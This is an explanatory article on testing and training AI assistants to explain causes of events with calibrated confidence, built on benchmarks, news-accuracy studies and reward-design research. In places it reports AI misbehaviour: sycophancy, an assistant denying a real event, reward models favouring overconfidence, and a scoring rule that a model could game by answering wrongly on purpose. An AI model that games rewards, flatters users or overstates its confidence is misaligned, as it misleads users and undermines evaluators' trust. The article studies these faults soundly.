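| Stocks tumbled today as investors panicked over a viral report predicting that AI will wipe out office jobs. The report set off a wave of selling in technology, finance and retail, and IBM led the decline. | The S&P 500 closed 1.0% lower on Monday 23 February. Falls of this size are common and often have no single cause. Fear of competition from AI very likely contributed (about 85%), because software and payment companies fell much further than the index. New US tariffs probably contributed too (about 60%), though the evidence is thinner. IBM's 13% fall is easier to explain: a post that day by Anthropic, about updating old software that runs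 on IBM's computers, almost certainly played a part. This uses closing prices and Monday evening's news. If a full list of importers shows that they fell no more than other companies, tariffs will look less important. |

The poor answer is an invented story made mostly from real facts. "Tumbled" and "panicked" are too strong for a 1% fall, and no evidence shows panic. The answer also presents one possible cause as established, leaves out tariffs, and links IBM to the viral report, although IBM had a more specific trigger of its own. The better answer is about three times as long, which is a drawback, but a user in a hurry could stop after its third sentence and still have the main point and the main doubt.

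The next question is why the First World War began in 1914.

| Poor answer | Better answer |
|---|---|
| Historians disagree about what caused the First World War. Some blame Germany, while others blame Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia, France or Britain. There are strong arguments on all sides, and the debate continues to this day. | Earlier crises had ended without a general war. In 1914, after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary chose to attack Serbia, and Germany promised its support. Russia mobilised to protect Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and France, and its invasion of Belgium brought in Britain. Historians agree on this sequence, and most accept that war was not inevitable and that no state was solely to blame. They still disagree about how much Germany's promise mattered compared with Russia's mobilisation. Whom to blame also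 depends on what you think a government owes to its neighbours when it feels threatened. |

Every sentence of the poor answer is defensible, but together they create false balance by presenting six countries as if the evidence against each were equally strong. The answer doesn't say what historians disagree about, so the reader can't tell that they agree on most of the events. It also addresses blame when the user asked about causes, and it doesn't explain why war came in 1914. The better version states its contrast in the first sentence. It gives no percentages because the sequence of events doesn't need them and the remaining disputes are partly about what "mattered" means.

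For an accident under investigation, suppose someone asks on 16 May 2025, eighteen days after the Iberian blackout, why it happened.

| Poor answer | Better answer |
|---|---|
| The cause of the blackout is still under investigation. Power grids are highly complex systems, and many technical, environmental and human factors can lead to an outage. It would be irresponsible to speculate before the official report. | As of 16 May 2025, investigators know roughly how the blackout unfolded but not why it began. On 28 April, power plants in southern Spain disconnected over about 20 seconds while the voltage on the grid rose. A failure to control voltage is therefore the leading explanation, but nobody has confirmed it. Officials have found no sign of a cyberattack on the grid operator. Many people blame solar power for making the grid less stable, but the usual version of that argument doesn't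 explain why the voltage rose. The European investigation should show why the first plants disconnected. If they did so before the voltage became abnormal, another cause will look more likely. |

The first sentence of the poor answer is true and relevant, but the rest adds nothing. The second sentence would fit any blackout, and the refusal to "speculate" omits published findings and leaves the rumours about hackers and solar power unanswered.

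The expert panel's final report later confirmed the better answer's leading explanation. But the answer missed the oscillations. It also understated the role of solar power by leaving out the fixed settings of renewable plants, although the argument it questioned was wrong.

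## Testing explanations for accuracy and calibration

A tester can measure calibration only on claims whose truth is eventually known. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained. But if an assistant gives an 85% chance that fear of AI contributed to a market fall, nobody will ever learn whether it did, because nobody can rerun the day without the fear. Most claims about why a market fell or a war began have the same problem, so a test has to use something else in place of a known answer.

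### Substitutes for a verdict

The closest substitute is an event that investigators later explained. A tester can give a model only the evidence available on 16 May 2025, ask why Spain and Portugal lost power, and mark the answer against the expert panel's report of March 2026. This works only if the model did not learn the report's conclusions in training. The method also favours events such as blackouts and plane crashes, which leave physical records and lead to long reports. Investigators rarely write such reports about a one-day fall in share prices, so a model that is well calibrated on accidents may still be overconfident about markets. Even a good report can leave gaps, as the one on the Iberian blackout did.

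Expert consensus can be used to test explanations of far more events, but such a test measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy. A test written in the 1930s might have used Sidney Fay's account of 1914 as its standard, and one written in the 1970s would probably have marked it down. Testing against consensus also penalises a model that relies on evidence from newly opened archives before most specialists do.

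Some documents, such as the minutes of a cabinet meeting, record the reasons people gave one another for a decision before anyone knew the outcome. But governments choose what to release, often after decades, and the people taking minutes know that others will read them. Minutes also can't show whether the event would have happened without those reasons. A market fall has no minutes, because thousands of investors decide separately.

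An explanation also implies predictions that nobody has checked yet. If tariffs caused a market fall, importers should have lost more than similar companies that import little. A tester can check this within minutes, and a live test such as Koijen and Levy's on share prices rules out memorised answers. But rival explanations often imply the same prediction. A prediction may also fail because some extra assumption is wrong, such as which companies import the most.

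Testers can also check whether the evidence a model received supports what it wrote, without judging whether the explanation is true. This works for any event, though a well-supported claim may still be false.

### Choosing causes from a list

*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to build systems that find the causes of events in the news. The test has 2,831 questions on 60 topics, drawn from reports published between June 2016 and November 2025. Each question names an event and offers four options, and the system must pick every option that is a direct cause. As evidence, it gets about 20 news reports per topic, which together average 28,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The organisers added reports that share keywords with the topic but concern something else. Of the training and development questions, 44% have more than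 one correct answer. Some questions include an option stating that none of the others is a correct cause.

A system scores 1 for picking exactly the right options, 0.5 for picking only some of them and no wrong ones, and 0 for picking any wrong option or nothing. This discourages it from mentioning doubtful causes. Suppose a system assigns probability 1 to option A, *q* to option B, and 0 to the other two. Picking A alone scores 1 − 0.5*q* on average, and picking both scores *q*, so adding B raises the expected score only when *q* is above two thirds. A system that maximizes its expected score would leave out a cause with a 60% chance of having contributed, though most users would want to hear about it.

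The organisers ran a pilot on 200 questions with models that had no special training for the task:

| Model | Score with the full reports | Score with a cleaned summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| GLM-4 | 58.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53.7% | 60.7% |

All three did better with the summary, so part of the difficulty is finding the relevant evidence. The competition drew 122 participants and 518 submissions. The winning system, AILS-NTUA, scored 0.95, the next two scored 0.91 and 0.90, and the last of the 19 on the final leaderboard scored 0.30. The winner used a graph to help retrieve evidence, had language models reason about it, then corrected logically inconsistent answers. Another team scored 0.88 just by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on the competition's questions with the options shuffled.

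The winner's score of 0.95 measures how well it matched the majority votes of three annotators, so it doesn't show that the winner can explain 95% of news events. The annotators labelled each candidate cause as having no causal relation to the event, a moderate one or a strong one. Their agreement was only 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The organisers discarded a candidate when all three annotators gave different labels and otherwise kept the majority's choice. Many of those majorities were probably two to one, though some of the disagreement may have been over "moderate" versus "strong", which matters less. Three language models also helped to build the test by scoring the candidates first. Some of the low-scoring candidates became wrong options, which gives an advantage to any system whose judgements resemble those of the three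 models.

A more basic limit is that the test rewards choosing direct triggers over background conditions. In Cao and colleagues' example of a flood, a system should pick prolonged heavy rain over global warming. Rain explains why the region flooded this week rather than last week, but global warming is the better answer to why it floods more often than it did in 1970. Because the questions don't specify a comparison, the marking applies the same one to every answer. A system tuned to this test might explain the Iberian blackout by the power plants that disconnected, and leave out the high voltage limit that had left Spain so little margin. A better test would state the comparison in each question and label each correct cause as a trigger or a background condition.

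### Writing explanations and listing rivals

Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether models can produce explanations, and the models in AbductionBench were much worse at that than at recognising them. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) has models write their own answers to 15,000 why-questions about real people, places and events. One question is why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. The three accepted answers are that An is not a South Korean citizen, that An was born in 2003 and Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi did not become president through a public election.

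The researchers built the questions by having GPT-5.1 propose general rules, such as when a traveller needs no visa, and keeping only those that two annotators both accepted. They filled in names and facts from Wikidata, a public database, and annotators added any other plausible causes. Strong models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, often gave wrong answers, invented facts or reasoned incorrectly.

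Each accepted answer in CommonWhy is a sufficient explanation by itself. For example, someone born in 2003 could not have voted in 1979, whatever their citizenship. A single cause is rarely enough to explain a war, so the dataset tests knowledge and logic more than the weighing of evidence. Its marking method is still useful because an answer can be right without matching one official explanation. Under the competition's stricter rule, an answer must give the complete set of causes.

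When several explanations fit the evidence, a test should also check whether a model can find them all. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles small enough for a computer to list every solution. In one, the model learns which parts of a system respond when someone disturbs each part, and must propose networks of cause and effect that would produce those responses. The test has three measures: *validity*, the share of proposals that fit the evidence; *uniqueness*, the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal; and *recovery*, the share of all possible solutions that the model found. Suppose ten networks fit the evidence and a model makes ten proposals. Nine fit but include only four different networks, and the tenth is wrong. Validity is then 90%, uniqueness 50% and recovery 40%.

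When 160 networks fitted the evidence, every network that GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4 proposed was valid, but they found only 71%, 72% and 58% of the 160, respectively, because they repeated some proposals. Letting models make three times as many proposals did not reliably increase this share, called recovery. On the hardest logic puzzles, it raised Claude Opus 4's recovery by 2 percentage points and lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's by 10.

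Asking a model the same question a few more times is unlikely to produce an explanation it rarely gives. If a model gives an explanation with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An explanation that a model gives 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of appearing in ten attempts, and it takes 69 attempts to reach 50%.

The models favoured simple solutions too. In one comparison on the logic puzzles, none of seven models found any of the more complex solutions. When Chen and colleagues asked for solutions of a specified complexity, four of the seven found some. But overall recovery fell for three models, including GPT-5, one of those four.

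An assistant could show the same fault by giving only defensible explanations of a war but omitting a well-supported rival. An ordinary accuracy score wouldn't detect the omission. Specialists can't list every possible explanation of a real event, but they can write down the well-supported ones before they see the assistant's answer. A tester can then count how many of these the assistant names. The count should exclude remote possibilities, or it will reward an assistant for overwhelming the reader with them.

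### Explanations that go beyond the evidence

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) audited explanations of events whose true causes the researchers did not know. They took data from phones, wearable devices and mood surveys in three studies of American college students, and picked days on which a student moved less, slept less or felt worse than usual. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, produced 14,922 explanations of what might have happened. The researchers call a claim *epistemic overreach* if it implies more than the data can justify, even if it is true.

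An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the same data as the model and answered 16 yes-or-no questions, in five groups, about each explanation. A "yes" meant that the judge found overreach, and a group's score is the average share of its questions answered "yes". The table gives the range of scores across the three studies when the prompt asked only for an explanation.

| Kind of overreach | Example | Score |
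|---|---|---|
| Cause | Naming a trigger that the data do not support | 0.30–0.39 |
| Confidence | Presenting a guess as clear or likely | 0.23–0.26 |
| Diagnosis | Inferring a mental state or an illness | 0.17–0.22 |
| Missing context | Treating missing data as a sign that nothing happened | 0.02–0.04 |
| Timing | Saying that a later event contributed to an earlier one | Almost 0 |

So the models usually identified the unusual day and the order of events correctly, then added a cause such as stress or fatigue. More data did not reliably prevent this. In the study with the most personal detail, which included students' classes and deadlines, the overall score stayed at about 0.17 regardless of how much data the model saw. In the other two studies, the score fell as the model saw more data. A model can use a deadline to tell a story about stress without evidence that the student was stressed,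 just as it can use a headline to explain a market fall without evidence that the news caused it.

A stricter prompt included instructions to keep to the evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference, and express uncertainty when support was weak. It lowered the overall score by 37% to 42%, for example from 0.168 to 0.098 in the study with students' deadlines. The benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT-5-nano's score fell by about 60% in all three studies, while Qwen's fell by only 6% in one of them. The prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than overconfidence. It also made the answers sound more careful, which can hide overreach, because "this may suggest stress" is still overreach if the data contain no evidence of stress.

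Two of the researchers checked the rubric on 100 explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and 86% of the time on individual questions. These figures compare the two people with each other, so they don't show how often the AI judge was right. An answer that said nothing about causes would get a perfect score of zero, so a test of an assistant also needs a second score for what the answer does explain.

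### Answers to news questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC and European Broadcasting Union, 2025) reports how professional journalists rated answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants 30 shared questions in 14 languages. Their journalists reviewed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, far more than the other assistants, which raised the total.

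Some why-questions were among the most troublesome questions, and others among the least. Excluding sourcing problems, 46% of answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" had a significant problem, compared with 16% for "Why does Trump want to buy Greenland?" The BBC and EBU suggest that assistants struggle with complicated timelines involving many actors and do better on stories that change slowly. One Copilot answer correctly said that Elon Musk had resigned as an adviser to President Trump and that people had argued over whether he had given a Nazi salute, but it misleadingly implied that the argument caused the resignation.

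The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions from individual broadcasters. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave an explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". Gemini also denied an event that had happened. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the space station after a mission planned for eight days, but when asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film.

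In this second round of the research, 37% of answers to the BBC's questions had a significant problem, down from 51% in December 2024, although the questions and the versions of the assistants were not identical. Each broadcaster also asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, which ordinary users rarely do and which may have affected the sourcing results. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, which describe assistants much weaker than today's.

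More recent tests by other organisations had mixed results. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, turned false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran into 30 questions for six chatbots. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that every chatbot spotted the falsehood when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots debunked most of the false claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same week, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation about wars and other subjects, in some cases after it had published a correction. Both results can be right because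 the tests used different questions.

### Scoring each claim

A single score for a whole answer mixes claims that are easy to check with claims that may never be settled. It is better to split the answer into four kinds of claim, as in this example about IBM's fall on 23 February 2026.

| Kind of claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | IBM's shares fell 13% | Price records |
| Sequence | The fall came after Anthropic's post about COBOL | The times of the post and of the trades |
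| Causal link | The post contributed to the fall | Comparison with similar companies, or a later inquiry |
| Weight | The post mattered more than investors' existing fears | Often impossible to check |

Facts and causal claims need separate scores. An answer with eight correct facts and two false causes would be 80% accurate but wouldn't explain why the event happened. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tests the causal link separately, using about 3,000 school examination questions that pair a statement with a possible reason. In some pairs, both halves are true but one doesn't explain the other. For example, one part of the brain controls movement and another controls coughing. The smallest Llama model accepted 12% of the genuine explanations and 13% of the true statements that explained nothing. The largest accepted 85% and 36%, respectively. Models were also more likely to accept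 a pair when its halves were closer in meaning. The questions are mostly about science, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Once a tester knows whether some of the claims are true or false, they can score the confidence stated for those claims. The usual measure is the *Brier score*. For each claim, the tester subtracts 1 from the stated probability if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

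Suppose an assistant makes ten claims at 90% confidence and six prove true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the assistant had given 60% for each claim, the true ones would have added 0.16 and the false ones 0.36, for a score of 0.24. Giving 50% for every claim always scores 0.25, so the assistant did worse at 90% than it would have by expressing no opinion.

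The Brier score also gives a model no reason to misstate its confidence. If a claim has a true chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first part doesn't depend on *p*, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. In the example, the first part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and overconfidence adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09.

Testing calibration alone can reward vagueness. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true. One assistant gives every claim 60%. Another gives 90% to 50 of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is much more useful because the first can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for the first assistant and 0.15 for the second.

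But a model can get an excellent Brier score by making claims so vague that they are almost always counted as true, such as "Economic factors played some part in the war", stated at 99%. To prevent this, people who have not seen the answers should write a fixed list of specific claims, and every model should assign a probability to each. The tester should then compare these probabilities with the confidence that the model's ordinary answer conveys, since a model may give 60% when asked for a number but word its ordinary answer as if the claim were certain.

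Small tests are unreliable because an assistant that is right 90% of the time will still get eight or fewer claims right in about a quarter of tests with ten independent claims. Claims about the same event are not independent, since one misunderstanding can make them all false, so 20 claims about one blackout are much weaker evidence of accuracy than one claim about each of 20 accidents.

### A test plan

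A test of an assistant's explanations should mix four kinds of question, because a model with a bad habit can do well on any one kind. A model that always hedges would look good if the test covered only unexplained events, as would one that always names a cause if it covered only settled ones. The numbers below are suggested for a test of 200 events.

| Kind of question | Number | Example | What to mark |
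|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 100 | Why did the Iberian blackout happen, using only evidence up to 16 May 2025? | Brier score on a fixed list of claims |
| Contested | 50 | Why did a general war begin in 1914 and not in 1912? | Share of well-supported explanations named, and whether the answer says what historians dispute |
| Unexplained | 25 | Why did the index fall 0.4% on a day without notable news? | Whether the answer says that the cause is unknown and still reports what is known |
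| False premise | 25 | Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery? | Whether the answer corrects the premise |

Along with the false-premise questions, the test needs questions whose premises sound false but are true, like the one about the stranded astronauts. Otherwise a model could pass by denying every surprising premise. Before each test, testers should also check whether anyone has found the cause of the events listed as unexplained.

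Measuring calibration requires questions with settled answers. Even if a well-calibrated model makes 100 independent claims at 70% confidence, the share that prove true will often differ from 70% by several percentage points by chance. The test can therefore detect serious overconfidence but not small differences between models.

The tester should put each question in several languages and in at least three wordings. For example, one user might ask neutrally why Russia invaded Ukraine, another why NATO provoked the invasion, and a third why Russian imperialism led to it. The answers can differ in emphasis because the assistant may need to address each user's assumptions. But the assistant should always give about the same probability that Russia would have invaded even if NATO had ruled out Ukrainian membership. In the toolkit for their study, the BBC and EBU list undue sensitivity to wording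 as an error, including *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

Testers can also repeat the same questions on different days. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a project that put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases. When an explanation changes, the tester should check whether new evidence has appeared, because only an unexplained change is a fault.

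Nobody can mark thousands of long answers by hand, so most testers will use an AI judge, and they need to test the judge too. It may mark down hedged answers because they sound less authoritative or because its instructions call for a "clear" explanation. It may also reward empty hedging. One of the sensor audit's 16 questions is whether an explanation hedges too little, so adding "may" could improve the score without adding any evidence. The judges in HistoricalMisinfo also differed widely in how many answers they failed.

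To detect this bias, the tester can write pairs of answers that have the same length and facts but differ in how confidently they state the cause. In half the pairs, the evidence should support only "probably", so the hedged answer deserves the higher mark. In the other half, the cause should be well established, so the unhedged answer deserves it. A judge that prefers the unhedged answer in both halves is penalising hedges, and one that prefers the hedged answer in both is rewarding hedges regardless of the evidence. In either case, the tester should rewrite the judge's instructions and run the pairs again. If the bias remains, people should replace the judge for questions on which the right answer is uncertain.

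## Training a model to explain with the right confidence

An AI judge that marks down hedged answers scores a test incorrectly. If a developer uses the same judge in training, the model learns to stop hedging and can become overconfident. Ordinary training can also make a model overconfident by rewarding only right answers.

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the *reward*, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. For open questions, the reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human ratings to predict which of two answers people prefer. For questions with a known answer, such as mathematics problems, a program can give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

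### Raters and reward models

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for the source of overconfidence in four public sets of human ratings. Raters disliked hedges, which appeared in 5.0% of the texts they rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. But they did not favour expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure", which were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

That difference is small, but a reward model that had learned from such ratings had a much stronger preference. Given only the opening words of answers, it scored plain openings 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The effect also appeared in finished models. Early versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than words of certainty, and the version trained on human preferences did the reverse.

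Newer reward models have the same bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached confidence scores to answers and found that reward models favoured high confidence whether the answer was good or bad. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models gave higher scores to wrong answers stated plainly than to wrong answers with the hedge. When the right answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

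Fein and colleagues also found that hedging corresponds roughly to one direction in a reward model's internal activity, and that subtracting this direction reduced the bias in all five models. The corrected models scored plain answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked incorrectly. But those questions had known answers. The best available answer to a why-question may need a hedge, and training with a reward model that is merely neutral about hedges won't teach a model when to use one.

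### Rewarding one right answer

Suppose a model assigns its most likely explanation a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, giving that explanation earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The reward is the same whether the model states 30% or 99% confidence, so it encourages guessing and doesn't discourage overconfidence.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with this reward. The average probability the model assigned to its own answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew. They also prove that, unless something preserves variety, the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response.

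This loss of variety matters for why-questions because it can remove rival explanations. In a medical test from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), 30 answers from a model trained this way contained about four different diagnoses on average, while a model trained to list alternatives gave about eight.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty from its reward:

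Reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model does best by stating 60%. In general, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average when the model states *p*. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

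Both parts of the formula are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the penalty were based on the logarithmic score, another common way of grading probabilities, a model could still gain by answering wrongly on purpose, even with the reward for being right. An answer given with an honest 60% confidence would score −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0.

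Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. They measured *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on the training task | Calibration error there | Calibration error on six other datasets |
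|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made the model more accurate on the training task and reduced the error there, but increased the error elsewhere. The penalty nearly eliminated the error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions the error was still large, at 0.21, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often summed to more than 100%.

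Ma and colleagues found a clearer loss of accuracy when they used Damani's reward on competition mathematics. They attribute it to a conflict between the two goals. In an overconfident model, the adjustments that make right answers more likely also tend to raise its confidence, which the penalty is meant to lower. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best possible model and not the path training takes towards it.

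Their remedy rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, so neither interferes with the other. The confidence target also draws on several attempts at the same question. Five correct attempts out of eight, for example, indicate a confidence of about 63%, whereas a single attempt can indicate only 0% or 100%. Across five mathematics benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) separates confidence from reasoning differently, by reading confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and adjusting it directly.

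### Several answers with probabilities

Multi-Answer RL, a method Puri and colleagues published in March 2026, trains a model to list several answers in one reply, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. One reply listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. If tuberculosis and pneumonia were on the reference list, the reply would earn 2 − (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.09) / 3, or about 1.69.

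Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 medical cases in which several diagnoses can be reasonable. When the model gave three diagnoses per reply, 77% were correct. With three separate replies from a model trained with Damani's single-answer reward, 65% were correct, and the replies used more than twice as much text in total. But the first of the three diagnoses was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. A developer who wants good rival explanations may therefore get a slightly worse leading one.

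The method also failed in a way that would matter a lot for why-questions. On a harder task, each question had one right answer and the model often lacked the information to find it. Fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer, yet its confidences in the three answers still tended to add up to 100%, which left no probability for an answer outside the list. Training did not correct this. Calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. Adding a "none of these" entry and rewarding it when the right answer is missing from the list might help, though Puri and colleagues did not test this.

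### Confidence in each claim

An explanation of a war contains many claims, and a single confidence score can't cover them all. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (April 2026), Liu and Wang train a model in three stages to break its answer into separate claims and give each a confidence score.

In the first stage, the model learns the format and how to make relevant, checkable claims. In the second, it sees pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences, and learns to prefer the one whose confidences better match which claims are true. In the third, it earns rewards for true claims, while the researchers keep these rewards from affecting the confidence numbers. When the model is in use, a developer can drop every claim whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

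With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of true claims on one benchmark reached 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for an earlier method that rewarded factual accuracy. On biographies, the share reached 65.9%, compared with 47.1%. The confidences improved less. Given a random true claim and a random false claim from the first benchmark, the model gives the true one higher confidence about 67% of the time, compared with 54% before training and 50% for guessing.

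Liu and Wang also tried training accuracy and confidence together with a Brier penalty. After this training, about 95% of the confidences were above 0.9. As more of the model's claims became true, it could easily score well by giving high confidence to all of them. Differences in the answers' content also outweighed differences in how well their confidences matched their accuracy.

### Making stated doubt match internal confidence

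A model's wording can also misrepresent its internal confidence, as Liu and Cohan found with hedges such as "probably". In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues train models to match their wording to their internal confidence. *Metacognitive* here means the model judges its own performance.

The model gives each sentence a confidence score, and the researchers estimate its internal confidence much as Liu and Cohan did, by comparing the sentence with other sampled answers. The reward is mainly for matching the two numbers, with additional points for right answers and for confidence that fits the truth. The model also predicts how close its stated and internal confidence are. If an answer's match is above average, an accurate prediction makes it count up to twice as much in training. Afterwards,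 another model replaces the numbers with suitable hedges.

After training on 2,000 factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average score for this match across ten datasets rose from 0.60 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help. Without the self-prediction step, Llama reached 0.77, but Qwen fell to 0.51.

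A developer needs known answers to award points for right answers and for confidence that fits the truth. The comparison of stated with internal confidence works without them, so a developer could use it alone on almost any why-question, though it would reward consistency rather than truth. A model that blames Germany in 19 of 20 answers can state 95% confidence and match its internal confidence perfectly, even if the evidence supports only 60%. For Llama, the self-prediction step improved the match between stated and internal confidence but worsened the Brier score against the truth from 0.20 to 0.26.

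*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's sampled answers differ, then converts that measure into a probability of error, a step that requires questions with known answers. A model trained to state this probability had a calibration error of 7.2% on trivia, down from 42%. On school mathematics, which it had not trained on, its calibration error was 3.2%, compared with 33% for a model trained with a plain Brier reward.

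### What carries over to why-questions

All these methods could improve the factual parts of an explanation, such as how far IBM's shares fell and when Anthropic published its post, but the causal parts are harder. Liu and Wang label a claim as true when an automatic checker finds supporting evidence through a search. The checker might mark "tariffs caused the fall" as true because it finds ten news reports that repeat the claim. A model trained on such labels would become most confident about the causes that journalists mention most often.

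Most of the experiments also used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and questions with short answers. A model that is still 21 points off after moving from one kind of factual question to another may do worse on a question about a war.

The work closest to why-questions rewards a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models on 2,400 abductive tasks, such as choosing the more likely cause of an everyday event. A third of the reward was for the right answer, a third for accounting for more of the observed details, and a third for reasoning from the evidence to the explanation rather than the reverse. An AI judge scored the last two parts.

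Across 11 new tasks, models trained with the combined reward were on average 7.4 points more accurate than untrained models and 2.7 points more accurate than models rewarded only for right answers. The largest gain was on murder mysteries, where one model rose from 26.4% to 57.2%, but it reached 56.4% with the answer-only reward. The effect on reasoning is more relevant to how a model explains events. In the one model that the researchers analysed, the score for exploring alternative explanations was 1.22 before training, 1.16 after training with the answer-only reward and 1.53 after training with the combined reward.

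These results suggest that a developer can train good habits of explanation even where few verdicts exist. They do not prove that the model's judgement improved, because an AI judge also scored the reasoning in the final evaluation. The tasks had fixed answers, and Salimi and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to questions without fixed answers.

### Where the reward could come from

**Events that are later resolved** give the most objective reward. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. On several dates for each event, the model searched only the news available by then and gave probabilities, which the researchers scored against the outcome. On later events, the model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score, which here adds the errors over all possible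 outcomes, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. The gain came partly from finding better evidence and partly from turning evidence into better probabilities.

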